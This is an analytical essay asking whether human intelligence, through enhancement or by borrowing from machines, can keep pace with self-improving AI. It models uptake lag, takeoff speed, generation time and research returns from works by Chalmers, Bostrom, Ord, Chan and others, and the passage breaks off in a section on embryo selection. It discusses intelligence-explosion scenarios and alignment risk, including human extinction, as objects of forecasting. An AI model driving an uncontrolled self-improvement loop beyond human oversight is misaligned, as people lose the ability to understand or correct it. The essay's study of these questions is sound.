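# Whether human and machine intelligence can keep growing together once AI improves itself

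## The idea of parallel growth and the objection to it

Parallel growth is the claim that human and machine intelligence will rise together, with neither leaving the other far behind. It links progress in AI to human enhancement, which means raising people's cognitive ability by genetic, surgical or computational means, such as editing embryos or connecting brains to computers. People who expect parallel growth think progress in each will help advance the other. People who doubt it point to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build still better ones. This process might improve AI much faster than anyone can improve a human brain. The philosopher David Pearce (2020), in *Humans and Intelligent Machines*, describes the possible outcomes as co-evolution, fusion or replacement. Parallel growth is a prediction of co-evolution, at least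 at first.

### Hsu's loop

Stephen Hsu, a physicist at Michigan State University and the founder of an embryo-screening company, made the case for parallel growth in *Don’t Worry, Smart Machines Will Take Us With Them*, an essay for the magazine Nautilus from around 2015. He argues that AI is hard because only a tiny subset of possible programs would behave intelligently, evolution needed billions of years to find one, and researchers have little idea where to look. The neural networks of the day worked, but the people who trained them did not understand their inner structure. Hsu grants that a researcher might stumble on a design she does not understand, but he finds it hard to imagine systematic improvement without deeper comprehension. He concludes that building better machines will require better human minds.

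Making people smarter will, in turn, require machine learning. Cognitive ability depends on thousands of genetic variants, each with a small effect, and only machine learning can extract a usable prediction from that many. Hsu uses such methods in his own research. Smarter people would then invent better learning methods, which would speed up the work on human DNA and produce still smarter people. Hsu's precedent is the computer revolution, which he credits to a handful of people like Alan Turing, who conceived a machine that keeps its program in memory and can modify it, and John von Neumann, who helped turn the idea into a practical design.

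He acknowledges the objection that tinkering with a machine is easier than modifying a species one generation at a time, and he gives two replies. The first is that genomics will soon allow rapid gains in biological intelligence. The second is that ethics will limit the tinkering once machines reach human level, since rebooting a sentient being with memories is different from rebooting an operating system. Both replies are weak. Even "rapid" genomics has a long generation time (the time from one version of a mind or machine to the next), because a person born from an edited embryo needs about two decades before they can do research. The ethical limit restrains only developers who accept it, and it is unclear why it would restrain an AI building its own successor.

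The claim is also narrower than the essay's title, since it covers parallel growth only for a minority and for about a century. In the future Hsu describes, enhanced people drive events for the next hundred years and are then "perhaps eventually surpassed". Ordinary people rapidly lose the ability to understand what is going on around them. He compares their position to most people's relationship with quantum mechanics today, which at most a fraction of a percent of the population understands well, though everybody uses its products.

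By October 2023 Hsu had conceded more. In *The Future of Intelligence*, an interview with the magazine The Latecomer, the interviewer suggested that AI would take off faster than genetic enhancement and leave it behind. Hsu agreed that AI progress may outstrip progress in genomics. He said that whether humans keep up with the machines, and for how long, would depend on alignment, meaning that an AI system pursues what its makers or humanity intend. Eventually he expected brains and machines to interface or merge, which is closer to Pearce's fusion. But in the same conversation he said that he does not think anyone can solve alignment in a rigorous sense, because the systems are too complicated to predict. By his own account, then, nobody can guarantee the condition on which parallel growth depends. He still discusses the two subjects together. *Polygenics and Machine SuperIntelligence*, the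 first episode of his podcast's 2026 season, covered embryo screening in the first half hour and frontier AI in the second.

One version of the idea needs no genetics. A post from the Foresight Institute, a technology think tank, discussed an article in The Atlantic by the futurist Jamais Cascio, who thinks that people are moving towards fluid, intuitive thought as they leave the rest to machines. On this view AI arrives in pieces and people use each piece as it arrives, so human-level intelligence is "a moving target". A machine that equals an unaided person has not yet equalled a person who uses all the earlier machines. This view is right within limits and probably describes the recent past better than Hsu's loop does, but it depends on there being something that people still do best.

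### The objection

*Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues) restates the statistician I. J. Good's old proposal that machines smart enough to make themselves smarter would find further ways to improve and quickly leave human intelligence far behind. Estimates of how quickly this would happen vary enormously. *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, which criticizes the idea, describes its strong form as a jump from the capability of one human to that of a whole civilization "in a matter of only days or hours". In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) thought it reasonable to guess that AI would go from slightly to vastly superhuman "within years". He noted that some people would say days, but based his own argument on the more cautious "within decades".

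Enhancement would not obviously prevent this. Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* reports a forecast that competing governments and companies will build machines able to outperform any opponent, "whether human or cyborg". Chalmers argues that enhancement that keeps a biological core is "at best a first stage" of an intelligence explosion (an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less), because biological processing probably has speed limits and the brain's architecture may impose cognitive limits as well. In *HIA and X-risk part 1*, tsvibt (2025) argues that amplifying human intelligence would lower the risk of extinction, and cites Yudkowsky's view that it is a way out, perhaps the main one. But that view assumes that somebody has already delayed artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people in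 every area.

The objection conflates a question about capability with one about motive. The first is whether humans, enhanced by whatever means, can keep up with AI that improves itself. The second is why, if they cannot, an AI able to advance without them would use any resources to bring them along. A person can be quite pessimistic about capability and still hopeful about motive, or the reverse.

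Chalmers lists four places that people could occupy in a world of superhuman AI: extinction, isolation, inferiority and integration. Only integration, in which people become superintelligent themselves, would count as parallel growth, and he sees two ways to get there. Superhuman minds might first arise through human enhancement, in which case people would have kept up by their own efforts. Or AI might become superhuman alone, and then enhance people because its designers made it value their enhancement. He adds that we cannot expect humans to survive in the long run if a powerful system values scientific progress but is merely neutral on human existence.

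### Borrowing the machine's advances

A common reply is that people will keep up with AI by adopting its advances. In *Criticisms of intelligence explosion* (2011), lukeprog, a member of the forum LessWrong, included this in a list of criticisms. He answered that human engineers cannot take a powerful algorithm from an AI and implement it in their own brains, and that an AI improving its own intelligence may not share how it does so.

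The point about neurobiology is true of today's brains, but it is a weaker objection than it seems, because people can benefit from algorithms they don't run in their own heads. Anyone with a calculator can beat the best mental arithmetician, and a programmer who no longer understands her old code can still run it. It is enough that the person and the tool together do better than the person alone.

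A diagnostic system that saw every patient in the country, though, would learn from more cases than any doctor could see in a lifetime, and it could draw on its memory of them in a way no doctor can. The doctor would receive its diagnoses but not the experience or memory behind them. Her capability can reasonably be said to have grown as long as she adds something, so that she and the system together outperform the system alone. Once she adds nothing, the pair is no better than the system, and only the system has improved.

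Whether parallel growth is possible therefore depends largely on what counts as human capability. If it includes everything that an AI will do on request, then humans keep up by definition for as long as the AI obeys, and the claim of parallel growth is trivially true. The claim is informative only if human capability means what people can themselves do, check or direct with the tools they have. The uptake lag is the delay between an advance made by machines and its becoming part of human capability in this sense.

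If people run the AI and own its results, they do not depend on its willingness to share. Otherwise, the plan of keeping up by borrowing from the AI depends on its goals, so the plan cannot serve as a fallback if those goals turn out badly.

Uptake lag already occurs. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who writes a newsletter on AI research, thinks that the early stages of the singularity, which he defines as the period when progress is faster than humans can make sense of it, have begun. His example is an AI system that proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, an open mathematical problem. Its developers report that it had a complete proof during the third day of the run, and that the proof passed a check in Lean, a program that verifies every step. People could therefore rely on the theorem within days, but the check does not reduce the time they need to understand it.

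### What would count as keeping up

Parallel growth can be called stable when the ratio of machine to human capability stays within a fixed bound. By this definition, growth could be stable even if machines were always ten times as capable as people.

Chalmers points out that the success of an argument for an intelligence explosion can depend on how intelligence is measured. For almost any measure on which the argument works, there is a rescaled one, perhaps logarithmic, on which it fails. Whether the relation between human and machine intelligence is stable also depends on the measure, because two quantities that double at different rates move apart without limit, yet the ratio of their logarithms can stay constant. Here, capability means the amount of a specific kind of work, such as sound research results, that humans or machines can produce in a month, so twice the capability means twice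 the results.

The models below are illustrations, and nobody has measured the quantities in them. Suppose first that machine intelligence doubles every year and human intelligence doubles every 25 years, or about once a generation. The human rate is a generous estimate for any enhancement programme now in view. After ten years machine intelligence has doubled ten times and human intelligence 0.4 times, so the ratio between them has grown by a factor of 2^9.6, or about 780. After 25 years the factor is 2^24, or nearly 17 million.

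There was no threshold at which AI "took off", and the machines' growth rate never increased. Any lasting difference in growth rates eventually has the same effect. If human intelligence doubled every 13 months and machine intelligence every 12, the ratio between them would still double every 13 years. So if people improve only on their own schedule, the objection does not require an intelligence explosion.

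Suppose that people gain capability by copying machines. Human capability today then equals machine capability L years ago, where L is the uptake lag. If machine capability doubles every d years, the ratio of machine to human capability is the growth that machines managed during the lag, or 2^(L/d). With a lag of one year and a doubling time of 12 months, machines stay twice as capable as people indefinitely. If the doubling time is three months, the ratio is 16, and at one month it is 4,096. The ratio stays constant under steady exponential growth because d is constant. If growth accelerates so that the doubling time keeps shrinking towards zero while the lag stays the same, the ratio rises without limit.

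*Machine intelligence, part 1*, a blog post by Sam Altman, now the head of OpenAI, gives an example of that kind of acceleration. It describes the progress of machine intelligence as "a double exponential function" that may look slow and then "go vertical". In a simple case, where the total number of doublings itself doubles every year, a one-year lag means being behind by a factor of 2 after the first year, then 4, 16, 256 and, after the fifth, 65,536.

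The formula also gives the longest lag that would keep the ratio at 16 or less: people must absorb each advance within four machine doublings. A doubling time of one year allows them four years, about the length of a university degree, and a doubling time of one month allows four months. If the doubling time fell to a day, as the fastest scenarios more or less require, they would have four days, which is too short for any surgery, training course or clinical trial.

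### The economists' version

Economists have had this model since Nelson and Phelps (1966), *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth*. In it, a frontier of known techniques advances at a constant rate, and the technology in actual use matches the frontier as it was some years earlier. The delay depends on education. Nelson and Phelps cited evidence from American farming, where better-educated farmers tended to adopt profitable innovations sooner, but acknowledged that some of the correlation might be spurious.

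In this model, practice and the frontier grow at the same rate. Education shortens the delay between them, which raises the level of practice but not its long-run growth rate. If the same holds for human enhancement, an enhancement that helps people absorb machines' discoveries faster would narrow the gap only once. If machine progress then sped up, people would need another enhancement to keep the gap from widening again.

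Nelson and Phelps found a fixed delay unsatisfactory because people have more reason to hurry when there is more to gain. In their second model, practice improves at a speed proportional to its distance from the frontier. The gap, as a share of current practice, then settles at the frontier's growth rate divided by a measure of how readily people adopt improvements. The table compares the two models, with that measure chosen so that they agree when machines double once a year.

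| Machine doubling time | Ratio with a fixed one-year lag | Ratio when uptake speeds up with the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 2 | 2 |
| 6 months | 4 | 3 |
| 3 months | 16 | 5 |
| 1 month | 4,096 | 13 |
| 1 week | about 4.5 quadrillion | 53 |

The two models give vastly different results solely because they make different assumptions about uptake. If a wider gap makes people advance faster, even weekly doublings leave them only about fifty times behind. That assumption suits a farmer who can see that his neighbour's new seed is profitable. It suits a mathematician less well if the results that reach her are further beyond her understanding each month, because a wide gap might well slow her uptake. In both models the ratio still grows without limit as the doubling time goes to zero, but they differ in how much acceleration people could tolerate before then.

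### The slow-part limit

In both of these models, the frontier advances without human help. In Hsu's essay, its advance depends partly on people, which improves their chances of keeping up.

If people do a fraction s of the work in a round of AI research at human speed, and machines do the rest k times faster than before, the round takes s + (1 − s)/k of its original time. The speed-up is 1 divided by that sum, and it stays below 1/s however large k becomes. Computer engineers call this limit Amdahl's law. For example, if people do 10 per cent of the work, machines that are ten times faster at the rest speed up the whole round by a factor of 5.3, machines a hundred times faster by 9.2, and infinitely fast machines by 10.

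If every round brings the same proportional gain, and machine capability doubled once a year before the speed-up, a tenfold limit on the speed-up means that the doubling time can never fall below 1.2 months. With a one-year uptake lag, the ratio of machine to human capability then cannot exceed 2^10, or 1,024. The maximum is 16 if people do a quarter of the work and 4 if they do half. Parallel growth is therefore stable in the strict sense as long as people remain a necessary part of AI research, but few people would describe a thousandfold gap as growing together.

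But the human share, s, is not fixed. Once machines are fast, it is nearly all that limits the process, so cutting it from 10 per cent to 5 raises the maximum speedup from tenfold to twentyfold. Anyone who wants faster progress therefore has a strong reason to cut it. *We Won't Be Missed*, by the economist Pascual Restrepo (2025), models the long run of an economy in which AGI can do all valuable work, given enough computing power. It distinguishes bottleneck work, which is essential for growth, from accessory work, which is not. As computing power expands, the economy automates all of the bottleneck work, while some accessory work may stay with people. The result is theoretical and depends on the assumption about what AGI can do, but it shows that people could keep their jobs and no longer limit the pace of growth.

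Hsu seems to expect much the same of research. In the Latecomer interview, he thought it possible that people will hand almost all science to artificial minds within the next hundred years, because those minds will be much better at it. The machines themselves would then need the understanding that he considered necessary for steady progress in his essay.

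## How fast self-improving AI could pull away

Once machines can do AI research without people, the gap between human and machine intelligence depends mostly on how fast that research goes. I. J. Good introduced the idea of an intelligence explosion in 1965 but did not say how fast it would be. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

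His argument shows that the next machine would be better, but not how much better or how long it would take to build. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out that an explosion need not follow if ideas become harder to find or some input to research runs short. Suppose a machine builds a successor 10 per cent better than itself, that successor builds one 5 per cent better, and the gain keeps halving. Every machine improves on its designer, but none is ever more than 22 per cent better than the first.

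### The case for days or hours

The best-known defence of a very short timescale is Eliezer Yudkowsky's. He debated it with the economist Robin Hanson in blog posts in late 2008, which are collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Yudkowsky expected a single AI project to jump suddenly in capability, over weeks or hours rather than years or decades. He compared ordinary progress to a bond whose owner spends the interest, so the payments don't grow. An AI that rewrites its own methods of thinking reinvests the interest, because its discoveries make it better at discovering. Yudkowsky thought this process would either peter out quickly or run away, since steady progress would require returns to diminish at just the rate that cancels the feedback.

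Hanson doubted that one project could get so far ahead. He imagined a company called UberTool that keeps its inventions to itself and uses each generation of tools to build the next, until it can dominate most industries. The nearest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that people use computers to build ever better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. He foresaw where computing was going long before others did, but his tools did not make his team radically more productive, even at making tools, and he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s. Hanson thought this was because a good tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones accumulate in a large community of builders and users.

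Yudkowsky attributed Engelbart's failure mainly to his weak feedback loop. On this view, a project's success depends on how quickly its output becomes an input to its next round of work. A computer mouse saves a programmer some time but doesn't make her better at inventing.

Hanson's point about community has weakened since 2008, because one company may soon be able to run a community of its own. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that a single leading developer has enough computing power to run the equivalent of millions of top researchers, once AI reaches expert level at today's running costs. Such a workforce would still lack the outside users who find out what a tool is good for. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, took over the gradualist side of the debate in 2018 with the post *Takeoff Speeds*, though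 according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* he still gives a fast takeoff about one chance in three.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three speeds of takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it. A fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff highly likely. In his account, the speed of improvement equals "optimization power", the skilled effort that goes into improving the system, divided by "recalcitrance", the effort that each further unit of improvement requires. If the AI supplies most of the effort itself, the effort grows with its intelligence, and progress accelerates for as long as recalcitrance stays low. In his model, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting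 level after 17.9 months and becomes infinite about three days later, at 18 months.

### Thorstad's doubts

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) replies that sustaining growth this fast over several orders of magnitude would be extraordinary, and that neither Chalmers nor Bostrom offers strong enough evidence for it. Rapid growth usually ends. A famous 1960 model extrapolated world population growth to infinity by 2026, but in 2019 the United Nations projected that population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

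Most of Thorstad's argument concerns what would end rapid self-improvement. One obstacle is that good ideas become harder to find. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, but fewer than one in the 2000s. The semiconductor industry kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years (Moore's law) only by using much more labour and money, and its research productivity fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. Thorstad thinks AI researchers would face the same decline, because it comes from the problem and not from whoever works on it. Physical limits and slow steps such as building factories would also hold back progress, and a single step that is hard to speed up is enough to limit the pace of the whole process.

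He is persuasive about the particular defences he examines. Chalmers holds that more intelligent designers build proportionately more intelligent systems, and supports this by comparing Turing with an average person. That is a single case from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made. Bostrom suggests that developers could improve an AI trained on a small database by letting it read the Library of Congress, but they could make that improvement only once.

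Thorstad is less convincing about measurement. He notes that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in measures such as chess ratings, and takes this as a sign that intelligence grows much more slowly than hardware. But chess ratings use a logarithmic scale. As Ord (2026) explains in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, if a program's rating rises by the same amount every year, its odds of beating a fixed opponent grow exponentially.

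Even where Thorstad is right, his conclusion does not show that human and machine intelligence can keep growing together. A burst that made machines fifty times as capable and then levelled off would fall short of the hypothesis he attacks, but it would still leave people far behind. Diminishing returns also do not settle how fast AI would improve. Better AI software lets the same computers run more AI researchers, whereas finding a drug does not add to the number of drug researchers. Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on whether this effect is larger than the diminishing returns.

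### The growth equation

A common way to model the feedback is

dA/dt = kA^p

Here A is the AI's capability, dA/dt is its rate of increase, k is a constant, and the exponent p sets how strongly present capability speeds up further progress. When p is 0, capability has no effect on progress, so A rises at a constant rate. When p is 1, a system twice as capable improves twice as fast, which gives exponential growth, like compound interest. When p is above 1, a system twice as capable improves more than twice as fast.

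Each doubling of A takes 2^(1 − p) times as long as the one before, so the doublings get longer when p is below 1 and shorter when p is above 1. When p is above 1, an infinite number of doublings fit into a finite time.

| p | Length of each doubling, relative to the one before | Time to infinity if the first doubling takes a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | never |
| 0.5 | 1.41 | never |
| 1 | 1 | never |
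| 1.1 | 0.93 | about 15 years |
| 1.4 | 0.76 | about 4 years |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 years |

Ord is not sure that anyone in the field believes capability will become infinite. The equation must stop describing the real process by the date at which it predicts infinite capability. Such a curve can still be useful if it fits for long enough before then.

The exponent p has an economic interpretation in a model of innovation that Charles Jones published in 1995. In the model, the rate of progress depends on the number of researchers raised to a power λ and on the existing stock of technology raised to the power 1 − β. If λ is below 1, researchers duplicate each other's work, so doubling their number less than doubles their output. If β is above 0, ideas get harder to find. If the number of researchers also stays constant, p is 1 − β, which is below 1, and progress slows as Thorstad expects.

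Now suppose that AI does all the research, and let A measure how efficiently AI software uses computing power. Doubling A then doubles the number of AI researchers that the same computers can run. The exponent becomes

p = 1 + λ − β

and growth accelerates if λ is larger than β, that is, if the additional researchers help more than the growing difficulty hurts. Ord adds that this is strictly a model of an efficiency explosion, since the researchers become more numerous without becoming more intelligent. He regards it as something of a lower bound, because AI could also work on its own intelligence.

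Yudkowsky's claim that self-improvement must either fizzle or run away fits this equation well, because an exponent of exactly 1 would be a coincidence. But much depends on assuming that growth follows a simple power of A. If capability instead grows in proportion to A log A, for instance, it follows a double exponential, the shape Altman described, which grows faster than any exponential but remains finite at every date. Ord finds that only a narrow range of cases behaves this way in a continuous equation, but that most do once improvement takes time.

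### Why the length of a round matters

The growth equation treats improvement as continuous, so each tiny gain speeds up the work immediately. In practice, developers improve AI in rounds. They change the design, train a model, and only then have a better researcher for the next round. Ord shows that whether growth can become infinite depends on the length of a round, or generation time.

His proof considers the number of rounds before a given date. If that number is finite, capability is finite too, because each round adds a finite amount. Infinite growth by that date therefore requires infinitely many rounds, which must shrink towards zero fast enough for their lengths to add up to a finite total. The gains from all the rounds must also add up to infinity. Together, these two conditions are necessary and sufficient.

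The condition on time is harder to meet. Suppose the rounds last a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter and so on. They shrink towards zero, but their total length has no limit, so capability would still be finite at every date even if it multiplied by an astronomical factor in every round. Ord contrasts this with rounds that shrink slightly faster, with the nth lasting 1/n^1.01 years. These add up to about a hundred years, and capability becomes infinite by then even if the gains shrink too, with the nth round adding only 1/n.

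Capability can become infinite in a finite time only if the generation time, the length of each round of self-improvement, keeps shrinking. A shrinking doubling time is not enough. If every round takes three months and successive rounds multiply capability by 2, 4, 16 and 256, the doubling time halves each round. Growth is then faster than exponential, but capability remains finite at every date.

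The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff worked out a simple case in 1985, which Ord discusses. Suppose that AI supplies all the labour needed to keep doubling the speed of computers, and that the first doubling takes 24 months. The AI researchers then run twice as fast, so the second doubling takes 12 months, the third 6, the fourth 3 and so on. Infinitely many doublings are complete by month 48. The first ten make the machines 1,024 times as fast and take all but the last day and a half of those 48 months. In a model like this, a takeoff of "days or hours" comes at the end of a process that has already been running for nearly four years.

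The end of the series is also its least realistic part, since it needs rounds that last a minute and then a millisecond. Training runs for leading models can now take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. If no round can be shorter than three months, the rounds in Solomonoff's example last 24, 12, 6, 3, 3, 3 months and so on. After five doublings, at month 48, the machines are 32 times as fast as at the start. Their speed then doubles every three months, or grows sixteenfold a year. This is very fast but steady exponential growth, and people with a fixed uptake lag of one year would stay sixteen times behind.

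Ord thinks something like this is quite plausible for AI in general. Growth would speed up while automation shortened the rounds, continue at a high steady rate once they could get no shorter, and level off as the AI approached some limit on what intelligence, hardware or training data allow. The steady rate in the middle assumes that every round brings the same proportional gain. But a larger and faster AI workforce might get more done in each three-month round, in which case growth would keep accelerating. Growth could not become infinite, because rounds have a minimum length, but it could still be explosive in the ordinary sense.

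### What could change within hours

Some improvement loops take far less than three months. In Ord's comparison, replacing the current method of printing chips takes decades, designing a better process for training a model from scratch takes months, and rewriting the scaffold around a model can take seconds. A scaffold is the software that gives a model its tools, memory and instructions. Developers can also give a finished model more training on particular tasks, or speed up the code that runs it.

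A takeoff of hours or days would require large gains from changes that can be made quickly. A thousandfold gain in three days, for example, requires an improvement of about 10 per cent every hour for 72 hours. Each change would have to make the AI better at finding the next one, and the AI would have to test each change within the hour, without a large experiment or a new training run.

Gains from quick changes tend to run out before then. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of kernels, the low-level routines that carry out a model's arithmetic on a chip. If kernels already run at half the hardware's maximum efficiency, they can become at most twice as fast. Quick changes also improve only part of the system, so the slow-part limit applies. Ord expects the same of an AI that repeatedly redesigns its own scaffold without changing the model inside. It might make some progress but seems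 very unlikely to take off.

A better way for models to learn could change this. Cunningham and colleagues mention that an AI built for narrow optimization might discover highly efficient learning algorithms that let a model update itself while in use. Training would then no longer require runs of several months, and the minimum length of a round could fall sharply. Chan and colleagues discuss more modest ways around long training runs, such as repeatedly improving the same model after its initial training, but say it is unclear how far these can go. A takeoff within days would first need a breakthrough in how models learn, and then many further improvements that depend on neither new hardware nor slow experiments.

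### How strong the feedback might be

Chan and colleagues, who include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and senior staff at OpenAI and Anthropic, try to quantify the feedback loop in which AI improves itself through software alone. They start with the size of the AI workforce. OpenAI's computers can generate about ten trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day, and in one set of tests models used about 500,000 tokens on a task that allowed up to eight hours. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a workforce equivalent to 20 million researchers. The true figure could be ten times higher or lower, but even the low end is far more than the thousands that leading companies now employ.

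What this workforce could achieve depends on the returns to research effort, which Chan and colleagues call r. In the notation above, r is λ/β, which is not the same as the exponent p. If λ were 0.6 and β were 0.3, for example, r would be 2 and p would be 1.3. Both exceed 1 when λ is greater than β, so either can be used to tell whether progress speeds up after full automation.

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill made the estimates from historical data on three subfields of AI research. Their central values for r lie between 1.2 and 1.9, which implies acceleration. Averaging over the subfields gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, so p is 1.39 and each doubling of software efficiency takes about 76 per cent as long as the one before. Chan and colleagues start from the current doubling time of roughly 4.5 months. After eight or nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress would be ten times as fast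 as today.

This timeline starts at full automation, which has not happened yet. The calculation also assumes that r stays constant and that nothing else slows progress. If extended without limit, the series becomes infinite at about month 19, only two months after the pace reaches tenfold, so it cannot describe progress well for much longer than the period Chan and colleagues apply it to. The calculation could also underestimate the speed, because it starts from today's pace, and the arrival of millions of automated researchers might itself raise that pace considerably.

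The input λ = 1.40 looks odd because it means that doubling the number of researchers multiplies their output by 2.6, which is hard to reconcile with the expectation that they duplicate each other's work. But the result does not depend heavily on λ. If λ is set to 1 and the ratio r is unchanged, the tenfold pace arrives after about 23 months.

The length of a round makes a similar difference. In the equation, every software gain speeds up research immediately. If gains take effect only at the end of a three-month round, the same improvement in software takes about 27 months, using Chan and colleagues' averages. Neither correction extends the estimate to decades.

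If r is below 1, progress would fade after full automation. In two of the three subfields the 90 per cent interval extends below 1, in one case down to 0.38. The data also come from years when computing power grew rapidly, so some of the gains that Ho and Whitfill attribute to better software may have come from more hardware, which would make the estimates of r too high. Estimates could also be too low, because most leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, and because a few brilliant AI researchers might be worth more than any number of mediocre ones.

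### The four frictions

Chan and colleagues list four things that could slow the loop down: diminishing returns, limits on computing power and data, tasks that are hard to automate, and processes that simply take time. Of these, r measures only diminishing returns.

Computing power could determine whether improvements in software alone produce an intelligence explosion. Developers test new ideas by training models, and according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, OpenAI used about 90 per cent of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and 10 per cent for the final training of its products. A larger AI workforce does not by itself increase the computing power available for experiments. If useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data available suggest that software alone cannot produce an explosion. Software might be enough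 if researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. They can already extrapolate from very small models for some purposes, and nobody knows how much better they could become at it.

Some software gains appear only at large scale. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, brings much larger gains when developers train with a lot of computing power than when they train with little. An AI workforce with a fixed stock of hardware might invent methods that it lacks the computing power to benefit from.

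The prospects for getting more training data differ by field. The supply of text on the internet is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress past 2028. In mathematics and programming, models can make their own attempts and learn from the ones that work. AI research is partly similar, because an AI can test a change and measure the result. Data is harder to get in biology, where experiments are slow, noisy and expensive.

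Chan and colleagues cite a theoretical result that sufficiently fast automation of both software and hardware research could set off an explosion even if some tasks resist automation, but there are no data on which tasks would resist it. They also have no direct evidence on how much slow processes, most importantly training runs, would limit progress.

### Whether the acceleration has begun

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the feedback is already strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress speeds up without any growth in outside inputs such as researchers or computing hardware. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. One point on the index is about the difference between two successive Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8.

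They derive a threshold for self-sustaining acceleration from past trends. Research effort and the efficiency of AI algorithms have both roughly tripled each year, which suggests that doubling research effort roughly doubles efficiency. If so, acceleration sustains itself only if each doubling of efficiency at least doubles effective research effort in turn. A doubling of efficiency raises the index by about 4.5 points, so effective research effort must grow by at least about 15 per cent per point.

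Cunningham and colleagues can only roughly calculate the actual gain. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not shown that AI made engineers any faster. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers reported being about four times as productive with AI. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 per cent per point, well short of 15 per cent. The true shortfall is probably larger, because Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely too high, and a gain in engineering is worth less than the same gain in research as a whole.

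The calculation is less reassuring than it looks, for two reasons. First, the 9 per cent is an average over more than a year, during which AI became steadily more useful to researchers. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last 8 points, the figure would be 19 per cent per point, which is above the threshold. Second, the threshold depends on the returns to research. If these are between 1.2 and 1.9, as in the estimates that Chan and colleagues use, the threshold falls to between 8 and 13 per cent. This comparison is loose, because Cunningham and colleagues count computing power as part of research effort, while Chan and colleagues count only labour. Even so, modest errors could reverse the result.

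Both groups think that the feedback is getting stronger. Anthropic estimates that AI completed 26 per cent of the company's research work with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1 per cent in March. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing used for coding by its own AI systems had grown a hundredfold in six months. These figures measure how much the companies use AI, and more use does not necessarily bring faster progress. In a forecasting study from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance that the growth of effective computing power (hardware and software together) would triple by 2029. The median superforecaster, someone with an unusually good record of predictions, gave 8 per cent.

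If an acceleration shows up in the data, nobody will be able to tell from the data alone how far it will go. Ord gives the example of an index that grows by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next and 30 per cent the month after. Growth that continued this way would always be faster than exponential, but would never become infinite. He suggests that governments require the leading companies to report their generation times, which would show how much faster the loop could get.

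### How far behind people would fall

The evidence supports a takeoff lasting months or years, which Bostrom would call moderate. It would start when AI can do essentially all AI research, and only if the returns to research are then above 1. The estimates fall well short of supporting a takeoff of hours or days, which would require the generation time to fall from months to hours and the quick improvements to continue. Such a takeoff hasn't been shown to be impossible, but nobody has identified a method that would produce it.

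The gap might also open sooner in some fields than in others. Cunningham and colleagues expect acceleration first in narrow capabilities, where a computer can check the answer, such as programming and mathematics. Machines could then be far ahead of people in designing algorithms while progress in biology, on which much of human enhancement depends, continued at closer to its present speed.

Even without a takeoff within hours, machines could improve too fast for people to keep up. Suppose that machine capability rises in step with software efficiency, as Chan and colleagues assume for the AI workforce. If capability doubles every 4.5 months and people take a year to absorb each advance, machine capability is about six times the level people have caught up to. At ten times that pace, capability doubles about every two weeks, and the same one-year lag raises the ratio to roughly 100 million.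 In Nelson and Phelps's second model, where uptake speeds up as the gap widens, the ratio at the faster pace is 28. With a fixed lag, keeping the ratio at 16 or less gives people 18 months to absorb each advance at the current pace and about eight weeks at the faster one.

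## Genetic enhancement

Genetic enhancement raises cognitive ability by choosing or changing the DNA a person starts life with. Hsu based his case for parallel growth on it. Companies already sell its mildest form, embryo selection, which adds a few IQ points at best. Stronger methods could in principle add far more, but nobody has made them work in humans. Nearly all of them would also produce a baby, who would need about twenty-five years to become a researcher.

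### How embryo selection works

Couples who use in vitro fertilization (IVF) often have several embryos, typically about five, and have to choose which one to implant. A laboratory can take a few cells from each embryo, read the DNA and calculate a polygenic score for a trait such as intelligence. Thousands of genetic variants (places where people's DNA differs) each raise or lower intelligence very slightly. Researchers estimate these effects by comparing the DNA and test results of hundreds of thousands of people. An embryo's score is the sum of the estimated effects of the variants it carries, and the parents choose the embryo with the highest score.

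Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019), in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, modelled this choice. In their model, the average gain over an embryo picked at random is

gain = m × 15 × r / √2

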